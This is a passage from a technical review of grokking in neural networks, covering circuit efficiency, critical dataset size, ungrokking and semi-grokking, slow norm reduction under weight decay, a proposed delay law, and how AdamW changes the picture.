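With κ = 1.2 the exponent is 3, so a table with half the norm of the other gets eight times the weight. The two tables favour different answers on a test question, and the mixture's top answer comes from the table with more weight. That is the generalising table, so the mixture gets every test question right, though with less confidence than the generalising table would alone.

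Varma and colleagues prove the result for any number of circuits and for a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power q. If κ is at least q, only the most efficient circuits keep any weight. If κ is below q, each circuit's weight is proportional to P^(−qκ/(q − κ)). Ordinary weight decay has q = 2, which gives the ratio above when κ is below 2, while at κ = 2 the more efficient circuit keeps all the weight.

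As κ approaches 2 from below, the two circuits must be increasingly close in efficiency for both to keep a noticeable share of the weight. If one circuit needs 10 per cent more norm than the other, the more efficient one gets 1.3 times as much weight as the other at κ = 1.2 and 5.6 times as much at κ = 1.8.

The theorem assumes that the circuits produce identical logits on the training set and that the network's squared weight norm is the sum of the circuits' squared norms. The second assumption fails when two circuits share weights, as they may in a transformer, where every mechanism uses the same representation of the input numbers. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a real network will mix its solutions.

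### The critical dataset size

The theory still needs a reason why the rule should be more efficient. Take a network trained with weight decay on some set of examples, and add one more example. The new optimum cannot be more efficient than the old one on average, because a more efficient solution would have been better on the original examples too. What happens next depends on whether the network already gets the new example right:

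- **If it does**, the example hardly changes the loss, and the same weights remain a good solution. This is the situation of a network that follows the rule.
- **If it does not**, the loss rises sharply, and the network has to spend additional norm to bring it down. A memorising network is in this situation with almost every new example.

The norm required for memorising therefore grows with the training set, while the norm required for the rule stays the same. With fewer than about five examples, memorising them surely takes a smaller norm than learning modular addition. The critical dataset size is the larger number of examples at which the two norms are equal. Some tasks may have too few possible questions to reach it.

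In 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add two five-digit numbers. By varying the amount of training data by hand, they narrowed down the point at which the model changed from memorising to generalising. With about 700 examples, it grokked, meaning that it first memorised the examples and generalised much later. They located the crossover by checking which runs generalised and did not compare the norms of the two solutions.

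There are about ten billion such sums, so 700 is a tiny fraction of them. In modular addition, by contrast, a training set near the crossover contains more than a tenth of all the questions. The theory predicts this difference, because the weight norm needed for memorising depends on the number of stored answers, not on their share of all possible questions. A critical size reported as a percentage of the full table therefore does not apply to a larger table.

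### Measuring the two efficiencies

To measure each solution separately, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of them. They trained some networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn, and attributed the whole norm of these networks to memorising. They trained others on large amounts of correctly labelled data and kept those in which more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits came from the wave patterns of the generalising rule. All were one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, with various weight decays, dataset sizes and random seeds, which determine the starting weights.

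The researchers recorded the correct answer's logit and the weight norm for each run, sorted the runs into six groups with similar logits, and plotted norm against dataset size within each group. As predicted, the curves rose for the memorising networks, which needed a larger norm to produce the same logits when there were more examples, and were flat for the generalising networks.

The seed made a large difference, however. Memorising networks had a much wider range of norms than generalising ones, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Among generalising networks, larger norms appeared to go with larger logits only when the runs shared a seed and a dataset size and differed in weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that the seed determines which frequencies the network uses and that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than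 others. If so, each seed would have its own critical dataset size.

The measurement has two weaknesses that affect where the curves cross. First, the training loss depends on how far the correct logit is above the wrong ones, which the correct logit alone does not show. Second, random labels may overstate the weight norm needed to memorise the data. A network that memorises true sums can reduce its norm by treating a + b and b + a as the same input, but it cannot do this when the two orders have independent random labels. If random labels do overstate the norm, the measured curves cross at too small a dataset size.

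*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports the weight norm during grokking on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The norm at generalisation was typically 0.42 times the norm at memorisation, so the squared norm had fallen to about 18 per cent of its earlier value. This is consistent with a more efficient solution replacing the memorising one, but the comparison does not hold the logits or the training loss fixed.

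### Ungrokking: losing the rule on a smaller training set

If the theory is right, a network that has learned the rule should stop using it when the training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions in addition modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. They called the resulting loss of test accuracy ungrokking.

Final test accuracy depended sharply on the size of the subset. It stayed close to 100 per cent for subsets above a certain size and fell almost to zero for smaller ones. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494, with ten seeds each. Training accuracy remained perfect in every run, while final test accuracy was poor on the smallest subsets and middling on some intermediate ones. When the experiment was repeated on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations, test accuracy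 again fell in many cases, often to nearly zero.

Ungrokking is stronger evidence than grokking that training favours solutions with a smaller weight norm. A network that fails to find the rule might need more time, but in ungrokking the network has already learned the rule, which still fits every remaining training example. A preference for a smaller weight norm explains why the network would replace it. Ungrokking also differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it trains on new material, because these subsets contain nothing new.

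### Semi-grokking: evenly matched solutions

Near the critical size, the theory allows the network either to learn only one solution or to end with a mixture of the two and middling test accuracy, as the simulation suggests for κ below 2. Varma and colleagues called a late rise to middling accuracy semi-grokking and looked for it in 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size because grokking takes extremely long with less data. They relied on variation between seeds to produce some runs in which the two solutions were evenly matched.

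At least six of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training. In one, test accuracy settled at 83 per cent after several temporary spikes. Many others spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy before they generalised fully. A run on 1,532 examples, 12 per cent of the table, went as follows:

- **At about 8 million epochs**, test accuracy rose to around 55 per cent and then stayed there for 10 million epochs.
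- **At about 18 million epochs**, the norm dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100 per cent.
- **At about 32 million epochs**, test loss rose again, for reasons that Varma and colleagues do not know.

They suggest that the network developed a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn. They also expect many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised completely with more training. Six cases out of 200 therefore show that partial generalisation happens, but not that these networks would finally settle on a mixture.

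The two experiments also give different critical sizes. A network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach a test accuracy of about 70 per cent, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns.

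The lower range is probably closer to the size at which the two solutions are equally good. Varma and colleagues found that, on the same small training sets, converged networks had a lower training loss if they started from the rule than if they started from random weights, so training from random weights had not reached a better solution that existed.

### Does the critical size depend on weight decay?

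Varma and colleagues argue that the preferred solution does not depend on λ, because efficiency compares two circuits at equal logits and this comparison does not involve λ. The argument is valid if one solution has lower training loss than the other at every weight norm, so that its frontier lies entirely below the other's.

Each solution has a curve showing the lowest training loss it can reach at each squared norm r. If the generalising curve lies below the memorising curve everywhere, the generalising solution can match the memorising solution's norm, and therefore its penalty, with a lower loss. It then has the lower total of loss and penalty for every λ. In the lookup-table model, the curves cannot cross, because both solutions have the same κ and one curve is a horizontally stretched copy of the other.

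If the solutions have different values of κ, the curves can cross. Suppose the memorising solution uses two layers and its margin grows as r, while the generalising solution uses three and its margin grows as 0.5 r^(3/2). With the exponential approximation to the loss, the curves are exp(−r) and exp(−0.5 r^(3/2)), which cross at r = 4. The lowest penalised totals are:

| Weight decay λ | Memorising solution | Generalising solution |
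|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.213 |
| 0.001 | 0.0043 | 0.0035 |

In this example, the network learns the memorising solution under strong weight decay and the generalising one under weak weight decay. If the memorising margin at a given norm is inversely proportional to the number of examples, the critical dataset size is 37 per cent larger at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 0.001.

The ungrokking experiments on addition modulo 113 show no such dependence. Varma and colleagues repeated them with several weight decays, and the curves of test accuracy against dataset size almost coincided. The transition was also independent of weight decay on most of the nine other tasks. The exceptions may be due to crossing curves, or to stopping the runs after 100,000 steps, which may have been too few for the weaker weight decays.

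Several newer papers report that a network generalises only when λ exceeds some threshold. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* describes a critical value below which networks memorise, and reports that they collapse when λ is too large. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* also describes a weight-decay threshold for the wave-based solution. These findings seem to contradict the claim that the critical size is independent of λ, but they would also arise if weaker weight decay only delayed generalisation until after the experiments ended.

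*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports a weight-decay boundary near λ = 1, below which generalisation is suppressed however long training lasts. But it counts a run as non-grokking if the run has not generalised within 150,000 steps. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, a weight-decay sweep from 2026, networks learning three tasks at λ = 0.1 generalised at around 152,000 steps, so the 150,000-step rule would have classified them as non-grokking.

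### Thresholds that reflect the length of training

Reported critical dataset sizes can also depend on how long the networks were trained. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the threshold for modular addition and subtraction at 25 per cent of the table and say generalisation is impossible below it. They trained their networks for 15,000 to 30,000 iterations. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, all 16 networks trained on 25 per cent of the data memorised it, but none generalised within the training budget. Neither result marks a general limit, because a network trained by Varma and colleagues generalised on 12 per cent of the table after 18 million epochs.

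Singh and colleagues also found a way to make a network generalise below their own threshold. They trained a teacher network on 35 per cent of the table for modulus 113, then trained a student on modulus 107 to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct answers. With 20 per cent of the table, about 2,300 examples, the student generalised quickly, while a network trained on the answers alone did not.

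They take this as evidence against explanations based on weight norm, because the student generalised even without weight decay and its norm kept rising. The experiment shows that a network can learn the rule without its norm falling. It is weaker evidence about the critical size, because the teacher's probabilities change the training loss and give the student more information per example. The two solutions therefore have a different trade-off between training loss and weight norm than they would with ordinary labels.

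Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, define the critical size as the smallest number of examples with which a network reaches a chosen test accuracy. For addition modulo 113, they found that this was about 2,000 examples, with which the network took about 3,500 steps to generalise. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, test accuracy stayed below 50 per cent. Their definition suits someone with a fixed training budget, but it measures the speed of learning as well as efficiency.

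A single seed can also give a misleading threshold. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* measures the share of the data a network needs to generalise, and describes the efficiency theory's critical dataset size as the mechanism behind this threshold. It makes the seed a controlled variable and shows how claims based on one seed mislead.

### Larger and smaller networks

The critical dataset size depends on the network as well as the task. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113, with 11 seeds per setting. A network of width 64 reached almost perfect test accuracy with 3,000 training examples, while a network of width 32 needed 4,000. At every width, test accuracy was intermediate over a range of about 1,000 examples below the number needed for almost perfect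 accuracy.

They also measured how many answers each network could memorise, using random labels but giving a + b and b + a the same one, which avoids the second weakness in the efficiency measurements above. Larger networks could memorise more. A network of width 8, which was too small to memorise all 3,000 of its training examples, memorised part of the data and then improved on the training and test sets together. Its norm typically rose during this improvement. Late generalisation with a rising norm can therefore be a sign that the network could not memorise its whole training set.

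However, the capacity to memorise the training set is not enough for grokking. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, networks with far more capacity than their data required still generalised immediately. The paper instead investigates whether the times taken to memorise and to generalise, measured separately, predict the model size at which grokking begins. Comparing these times fits the third condition of Varma and colleagues, since a network that learns the rule as fast as it memorises has no delay before it generalises.

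Zhu and colleagues found the opposite effect of size on film reviews, where larger networks needed more data to reach the same accuracy. The two experiments are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues looked for the jump to a rule that answers every question correctly, while accuracy on the film reviews rose gradually and peaked at about 87 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also multiplied the starting weights by ten to produce grokking, which may delay large networks more than small ones. Neither group measured the weight norm of the two solutions at different widths, so it is unclear whether efficiency explains either trend.

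Making the network memorise unrelated material as well can have a much larger effect. When Huang and colleagues mixed modular addition with a pure memorisation task, test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than addition alone required. The efficiency account does not predict this by itself, because a network has to store the unrelated answers whichever way it does the addition.

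### When the rule also has to store facts

In modular addition, the weight norm needed to implement the rule stays the same as training data is added, but it changes in tasks where the rule operates on stored facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue et al., 2024) studied such a task with an eight-layer transformer. The training set contained basic facts, such as who someone's wife is and when she was born, and inferred facts, such as the birth year of someone's wife. The actual data used random entities and relations instead of names and dates. The model was tested on inferred facts that were missing from the training set.

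With 2,000 entities and 7.2 inferred facts for every basic one, the network fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps, when its test accuracy was still no higher than 9.2 per cent. It reached nearly perfect accuracy after about 50 times as many steps. Wang and colleagues then varied the data in two ways:

- **More inferred facts per basic fact.** The network generalised faster. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7 per cent on the test before it had finished fitting the training set.
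- **More entities at a fixed ratio of 9.** The training set grew, but the gap between the training and test curves, measured in epochs, stayed about the same.

They conclude that the critical factor is the data's distribution, not its size. Their explanation still relies on circuit efficiency, measured roughly by how many facts a network stores. Let A be the number of basic facts and φ the ratio of inferred facts to basic ones. A memorising network stores every fact separately, (1 + φ)A in total. A network that uses the rule looks up one basic fact in its lower layers and a second in its upper layers, so it stores at most two copies of each, or 2A. The memorising network therefore stores at least (1 + φ)/2 times as much, which is 4.1 times at φ = 7.2 and 9.5 times at φ = 18, regardless of the number of entities.

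The result shows that dataset size alone does not determine which solution the network learns, but it does not contradict the reasoning behind the critical size. In modular addition, additional questions increase the weight norm needed for memorising but not for generalising. Additional entities increase the norm needed for both solutions in proportion, so neither gains an advantage. In both cases, the outcome depends on how much more the memorising solution has to store than the generalising one.

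However, this count is too crude to predict a threshold. By this count, the rule needs fewer stored facts than memorising as soon as φ exceeds 1. *Grokking in the Wild*, a 2025 study that applies the ratio to real questions requiring several facts, reports approximate thresholds of 3.6 for slow generalisation and 18 for fast generalisation, both of which depend on the architecture. A stored fact may also need a different norm in different layers. Wang and colleagues did not measure the norms, but they did confirm that more weight decay made generalisation faster.

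The storage argument also explains where the rule fails. Wang and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the basic facts and used them in no inferred training fact. The network could not combine these facts even after 2 million steps. Storing a second copy of them in the upper layers would have increased the weight norm without reducing the training loss. When the task was to compare two entities, the network looked up both facts in the same layers, so it needed no second copy and generalised to the set-aside facts as well. The more efficient solution can thus be a rule that works only for the facts the network had to combine during training.

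### Estimating the crossover on a new task

The following procedure estimates where a network changes from memorising to generalising. It compares the training loss and weight norm of the two solutions, because these determine the penalised loss.

1. **Measure the memorising solution.** Train networks on random labels at several dataset sizes, with several weight decays and at least five seeds each. Give the same random label to questions that the true rule must answer identically, such as a + b and b + a. Record the final training loss and squared norm.
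2. **Measure the generalising solution.** Train on as much correctly labelled data as possible and keep the networks that also answer held-out questions correctly. Vary the weight decay and seed in the same way.
3. **Compare at equal loss.** Choose a training loss that both kinds of network reach and plot the squared norm against dataset size. The estimate is the size at which the memorising curve rises above the generalising one. Repeat this at a much lower loss. If the estimate moves, the loss-norm curves cross and the critical size depends on λ.
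4. **Test the estimate from both sides.** Train networks on subsets above and below the estimated size, some from random weights and some from a network that already follows the rule. If the two kinds of start disagree, compare their penalised totals, since the lower total shows which solution weight decay favours.
5. **Extend the runs near the boundary.** Continue them for several times as long, and report any failure to generalise together with the number of steps.

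For instance, suppose that at a training loss of 0.001, memorising requires a squared norm of 400 with 1,000 examples and 640 with 2,000, while the rule requires 520 in both cases. Linear interpolation puts the crossover at 1,500 examples. If the rule's squared norm varies by 10 per cent either way between seeds, the estimate ranges from about 1,280 to 1,720, so a range is more informative than a single number.

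For tasks with stored facts, the horizontal axis should be the number of inferred facts per basic fact, with the number of basic facts held constant. Random labels should replace only the inferred facts, because both solutions have to store the basic ones.

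## How long training takes to reach the preferred solution

A training run does not always reach whichever of two solutions has the lower penalised loss. The network usually fits its training data quickly, reaching an exact fit near its starting weights, and then has to move to a solution with a smaller norm. When weight decay is weak, this second stage takes most of the training time, so if training stops too early, memorising can look like the preferred solution.

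### Two speeds in one small example

The earlier network with two weights and the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² shows both stages. This time it starts at (−1, 1). The calculation is easiest under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η ordinary steps, or 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Each weight w then changes at the rate

dw/dt = −2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) − λw.

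Adding and subtracting the equations for the two weights gives one equation for their sum s and another for their difference d = w₂ − w₁:

ds/dt = 8 − (4 + λ)s

dd/dt = −λd

The sum approaches 8/(4 + λ) at a rate of about 4. The difference shrinks at the rate λ because, as in the earlier runs, the loss gradient does not affect it. The table below shows the run at λ = 0.1. Its last column gives the average squared error on new pairs of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, where the right answer is their sum.

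| Time | Weights | Training loss | Squared norm | Error on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | (0.05, 1.86) | 0.007 | 3.48 | 1.64 |
| 10 | (0.61, 1.34) | 0.002 | 2.17 | 0.27 |
| 46 | (0.97, 0.99) | 0.002 | 1.90 | 0.001 |

After one unit of time, the network nearly fits its training example, and its weights are close to (0, 2), where training without weight decay would end. Reducing the difference between the weights a hundredfold takes ln(100)/λ units of time, or about 46 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.001 it would take about 4,600, though the sum of the weights would settle as quickly as before.

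Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained this network from the same starting point. The training loss fell very low within about 10 steps, but the test loss took a few hundred. With smaller values of λ, the final training loss was lower and the network generalised later.

### Norm reduction along the zero-loss set

Musat and Boursier and colleagues independently proved that larger networks behave in the same way when λ is small. The run first follows almost the same path as it would without weight decay, until it reaches the zero-loss set, which contains all weight settings with zero training loss. It then moves along this set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest:

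dθ/dt = −λPθ

Here P keeps only the part of the vector θ that points along the set. Measuring time in units of 1/λ removes λ from the equation, so for small λ, the strength of weight decay determines how fast a run moves through the second stage but not which path it takes.

The proof by Boursier and colleagues also explains the plateau between fitting and generalisation. The run gets close to its first exact fit at a time of order ln(1/λ), but the norm changes noticeably only at a time of order 1/λ. At λ = 0.001, ln(1/λ) is about 7 and 1/λ is 1,000. Lowering λ therefore hardly delays the fit but greatly delays generalisation.

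The second stage follows the set because the loss gradient near it is almost perpendicular to it. With squared error, the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the training examples. Moving along the set doesn't change those outputs, so the gradient at a nearby point has almost no component in that direction. Musat proves that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set. In one of his examples, the loss is (y − x²)², which is zero on a parabola. On the inner side of the curve, the gradient is about 2.2 degrees from perpendicular at a distance of 0.1 from the point (1, 1), and about 0.2 degrees at a distance of 0.01.

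Weight decay pulls the weights straight towards zero, which would usually take them off the set. The loss gradient pushes them back, and the two forces balance at a distance from the set proportional to λ. In the two-weight example, the sum stops 0.049 short of 2 at λ = 0.1. The loss gradient doesn't oppose the part of the pull that points along the set, so the weights keep moving in that direction.

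### Where the proofs apply

Both proofs describe gradient flow in the limit of vanishing weight decay, so they leave out the noise of random batches and the rescaled steps of AdamW. They also require:

- a smooth network, which strictly excludes ReLU;
- a loss that reaches its minimum at finite weights, which excludes cross-entropy once the network fits every example;
- a smooth zero-loss set, with the loss curving upwards in every direction that leaves it.

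The second condition matters most for this subject, because many of the modular addition experiments use cross-entropy. Boursier and colleagues leave that case open.

The third condition can fail at singular points, where the set may cross itself or have a sharp tip. Musat shows that almost all choices of training targets produce no such points, but targets that follow a simple rule can be among the exceptions. Boursier and colleagues trained a network on 12 examples of a function with only three non-zero coefficients. At the sparsest solution, small changes in the weights can move the 12 outputs in only three independent directions, so this solution is a singular point. They note that the smallest-norm solution may be a singular point in sparse and low-rank problems, and that their theorem about the end of training does not cover this case.

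The second stage ends where no small movement along the set reduces the norm further. This can be a local minimum, so the theorems do not guarantee the smallest norm on the whole set, even when all their conditions hold.

### Experiments on the two stages

Boursier and colleagues ran three experiments with squared error, with times given in the units of gradient flow:

| Task | λ | Near-zero training loss | Much better generalisation |
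|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a matrix with half its entries missing | 0.001 | About 1 | About 10,000 |
| Fitting 10 points with a two-layer ReLU network | 0.001 | By 1 | By about 100,000 |
| Fitting the 12 examples of the sparse function | 0.0001 | By 100 | By about 100,000 |

The norm began to fall at around 1/λ, but the better solution took 10 to 100 times longer to appear. Experimenters can therefore use 1/λ to estimate when the drift will begin, but it can be much too short an estimate of when training will finish.

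In the matrix task, a 20 × 20 matrix combined three patterns, and the network could represent up to ten. The network first fitted the visible entries with ten large singular values. During the slow stage, seven of these decayed towards zero and the other three approached the correct values. The theorem does not cover the ReLU network, but that network behaved similarly. The function it learned passed through the same points at the start and end of the slow stage, but had fewer bends between them at the end.

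Musat trained five small ReLU networks on addition modulo 11 and compared the change in their weights over ten steps with the direction that reduces the norm fastest along the zero-loss set. The two were most similar during grokking. This is better evidence for the theory than a falling norm alone, because many other directions also reduce the norm.

He then simulated a two-layer network on addition modulo 37 while keeping the training loss at exactly zero. At every step, he set the second layer to the smallest-norm weights that fit the training data exactly, given the current first layer. He updated the first layer to reduce the two layers' total squared norm. Test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps but became perfect after about 2,000. The first layer also learned to place the numbers on circles, as in the networks that Nanda and colleagues examined. In this simulation,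 reducing the norm while keeping the loss at zero was enough to produce both the delay and the rule.

### Early and late biases

The first solution that fits the training data exactly depends heavily on the starting weights. If they are large, the network can fit the data through small relative changes to them, without learning new features. Researchers call this the lazy regime, in contrast to the rich regime, where the network does learn new features. The lazy regime's solution is close to that of the neural tangent kernel. Large starting weights therefore bias early training towards the kernel's solution, while weight decay biases late training towards a small norm.

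Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proved in 2023 that the conflict between these biases can produce grokking. According to Boursier and colleagues, the proof applies to networks whose outputs scale as a power of the weights. It shows that, as the starting weights go to infinity and λ goes to zero together, the network comes close to a stationary point of the norm at some late time. Boursier and colleagues' own theorem does not require large starting weights. It also describes the path between the two solutions and where training ends, but it excludes the classification tasks for which a late bias exists even without weight decay.

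That exception matters for judging a run without weight decay (λ = 0), because under cross-entropy, gradient descent alone can slowly increase the normalised margin after the network fits the training set. Boursier and colleagues say the work by Lyu's group shows that without weight decay, the change tends to come much later and less sharply. They also say they know of no delayed generalisation in regression without weight decay. The molecule experiment by Liu and colleagues appears to be a counterexample, since its test loss dropped sharply late in training with λ = 0, although it did not use gradient flow.

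### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the number of steps between memorising and generalising:

delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(V_mem / V_post)

V_mem is the squared norm when training accuracy reaches 99 per cent, and V_post is the squared norm after generalisation. The rate γ is ηλ for stochastic gradient descent and reportedly at least ηλ for AdamW.

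Their derivation starts from an exact fit, where the loss gradient is zero and each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. If the weights kept shrinking this way, the squared norm would fall exponentially from V_mem, and the time to reach V_post would grow with the logarithm of V_mem/V_post. They prove upper and lower bounds of this form, assuming the network is approximately linear in its weights near an exact fit.

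The argument does not account for the loss gradient's resistance to weight decay. In the two-weight example with very small λ, the squared norm during the slow stage is 2 + 2exp(−2λt). It falls from 4 towards 2 and comes within 1 per cent of 2 after 2.3/λ units of time, whereas the formula gives ln(2)/λ, or 0.69/λ. The formula depends on λ in the right way, but the logarithm of the norm ratio does not describe how long the weights take to approach the lowest-norm point of the zero-loss set.

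Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with AdamW, using a learning rate η of 0.001 and weight decay λ of 1. The squared norm fell exponentially towards a floor at a rate of 0.0014 per step. They compare this rate with ηλ = 0.001 and attribute the difference to AdamW's adaptive steps. However, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1 per cent per step, which reduces the squared norm by about 0.2 per cent. The observed rate is therefore slower than weight decay alone would produce, as one would expect if the loss gradient were counteracting some of the decay.

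### How closely the delay follows 1/λ

Truong and colleagues then varied λ, with ten seeds at each value and half of the addition table for training. The final column multiplies λ by the average delay after memorising, calculated from their reported results:

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking | Squared norm at memorising | Squared norm after grokking or at the end | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
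| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | None | 14,808 | 15,060 | None |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | None | 14,686 | 11,877 | None |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 1,210 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 1,070 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 990 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | None |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | None | None | 232 | None |

When λ rose from 0.1 to 1, the step at which networks grokked fell by a factor of six, rather than the ten expected if it were proportional to 1/λ. This is mostly because the step count includes the time needed to memorise, which rose from about 600 to 1,100 steps. The delay between memorising and grokking fell by a factor of about 12, so λ times the delay stayed between 990 and 1,260.

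Including the norm ratio makes the fit worse. Dividing λ times the delay by the logarithm of the ratio, as the formula requires, gives values from 434 to 625. Truong and colleagues attribute the departure from 1/λ to stronger weight decay compressing the ratio, but in their data the logarithm of the ratio rises from 1.94 at λ = 0.1 to 2.28 at λ = 1.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* reports a similar departure from inverse proportion for the total time, with a fitted power-law exponent of 0.757 instead of 1. The sixfold change in Truong and colleagues' experiments corresponds to an exponent of 0.78.

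The formula predicts the direction of changes in the delay better than their size. When Truong and colleagues raised the modulus from 53 to 127, the ratio of the norms and the delay both fell, and predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91 across 49 runs. But the average prediction fell only from 1,679 to 1,004 steps, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. A larger modulus also meant more training examples, which can speed up generalisation for other reasons.

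Changing the learning rate is a harder test of the prediction. Lowering it from 0.002 to 0.0001 should lengthen training twentyfold if the norm ratio stays the same, but the average time to grok rose about 120-fold, from 840 to 100,350 steps. One of the five runs at the lowest rate did not grok at all. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm at memorisation may also depend on the learning rate, but the norm affects the predicted time only through a logarithm, so it would have to change greatly to explain the sixfold error.

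They also propose using the formula to set a training budget. An experimenter records the squared norm when the network memorises the training data, fits its decline over the next 100 steps, and continues training for 1.5 times the predicted delay. On 60 seeds with the same settings, the average error was 34.6 per cent, and 57 of the predictions were too long. Delays in this setting vary by only about 19 per cent between seeds, so the average of a few earlier runs would predict the delay better. The formula would be more useful in a new setting, where no earlier runs exist, but this experiment did not test that.

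### Too little and too much weight decay

The failures at λ = 0.01 and λ = 5 have different causes. At λ = 0.01, the networks had memorised the training set, but training stopped after 15,000 steps. If λ times the delay stays near 1,200, they would have needed about 120,000. Their squared norm had fallen by 19 per cent, so the slow stage was under way. Truong and colleagues conclude that these networks had no gap in norm to cross, but they compare the norm at memorisation with the norm when the run stopped, which was before the networks had reached the generalising solution.

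If runs in this setting stopped at 15,000 steps, the threshold would appear to be near λ = 0.08. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* reports a threshold of 0.0158 for a four-layer transformer on the same task with the same learning rate. Such thresholds, like those discussed earlier, depend partly on how long the runs last.

At λ = 2, only three of Truong and colleagues' ten networks generalised, all very late, and at λ = 5 none did. At these values, the weights shrink so much that the network has difficulty forming either solution. The upper limit on λ also depends on the network. The four-layer transformers still grokked at λ = 2, in an average of 83 epochs, and collapsed at λ = 10.

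Plain stochastic gradient descent failed at λ = 1, where AdamW succeeded. In all five runs, the squared norm fell almost to zero and the network never memorised. The simplest explanation, based on the frontier, is that stochastic gradient descent was probably moving towards the preferred solution, which at this λ has all weights at zero and computes nothing. Truong and colleagues instead treat the result as a failure to reach the memorising solution. A network with all weights at zero has a cross-entropy loss of ln(97), or 4.57. Because the penalty at λ = 1 is half the squared norm, any better solution would need a squared norm below 9.1. The generalising networks trained with AdamW had squared norms of about 233, but the same λ does not impose the same trade-off under AdamW.

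### Finding out why a run stopped short

Training for longer does not usually get a run out of a local minimum. Suppose a network has a single weight w, an output of w² − 2w and a target of 3. Both w = 3 and w = −1 fit the target exactly, with squared norms of 9 and 1. Under gradient flow with weak weight decay, a run from w = 4 settles just below 3 and never reaches −1, because it would have to pass through w = 1, where the loss is 16. In a larger network, the set of zero-loss solutions can have separate pieces like these, or a single connected piece with several local minima of the norm.

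The logs usually separate the possibilities if they include the training loss without the penalty, the squared norm and the test accuracy:

| Cause | Training loss | Squared norm | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget too small | Low and almost flat | Still falling slowly | Train for longer, or raise λ moderately |
| Local minimum | Low and flat | Flat, but higher than in another run at the same loss | Start from other weights and compare penalised totals |
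| Weight decay too strong | Never becomes low | Stays small or falls towards zero | Lower λ |

Once a run has memorised the training data, a useful measure of its progress is λ multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all later steps. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, networks generalised when this reached about 1 to 1.3. Musat's simulation needed about 2, and the experiments by Boursier and colleagues needed 10 or more. A value of 0.1 means the slow stage has barely begun. Lowering the learning rate steadily to zero halves the sum, so it produces half as much shrinkage as keeping the rate constant for the same number of steps.

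A run may not have reached a local minimum even if its weight norm has stopped changing. The semi-grokking run of Varma and colleagues stayed at middling accuracy for 10 million epochs before its norm suddenly dropped. Under plain gradient descent, a better check is to compute the loss gradient on the whole training set and compare the length of ∇L(θ) + λθ with that of λθ. At a minimum, the two terms cancel. In the two-weight example, the sum is 35 per cent as long as λθ at time 10 and 1 per cent as long at time 46. The sum can also be small on a very gentle slope or at a saddle point, so it is still necessary to restart training from different weights. AdamW needs a different check because it does not balance these two terms.

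Training for longer can also make a network lose accuracy. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* reports on 20 networks trained for 20,000 epochs, at four values of λ between 0.1 and 2. Only 16 retained their accuracy to the end. It is therefore useful to save the weights regularly during a longer run, since the final ones may be worse than those from the middle of training.

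## Which norm the optimiser and the architecture actually shrink

The frontier of training loss against squared Euclidean norm describes networks trained by plain gradient descent with weight decay, but many of the modular addition experiments used AdamW. Many image classifiers and language models also contain normalisation layers, which let the norm of some weights change without affecting the outputs. Before applying the frontier to either kind of network, we need to find out which norm, if any, its training reduces.

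### Where AdamW comes to rest

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then moves the weight by −ηm/√v. If the gradient is steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so all weights move at about the same speed.

Weight decay can enter this procedure in two places. An L2 penalty adds λθ to the gradient before Adam computes the averages. Decoupled weight decay, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced with AdamW, keeps λθ out of the averages and shrinks the weights separately:

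θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηm/√v

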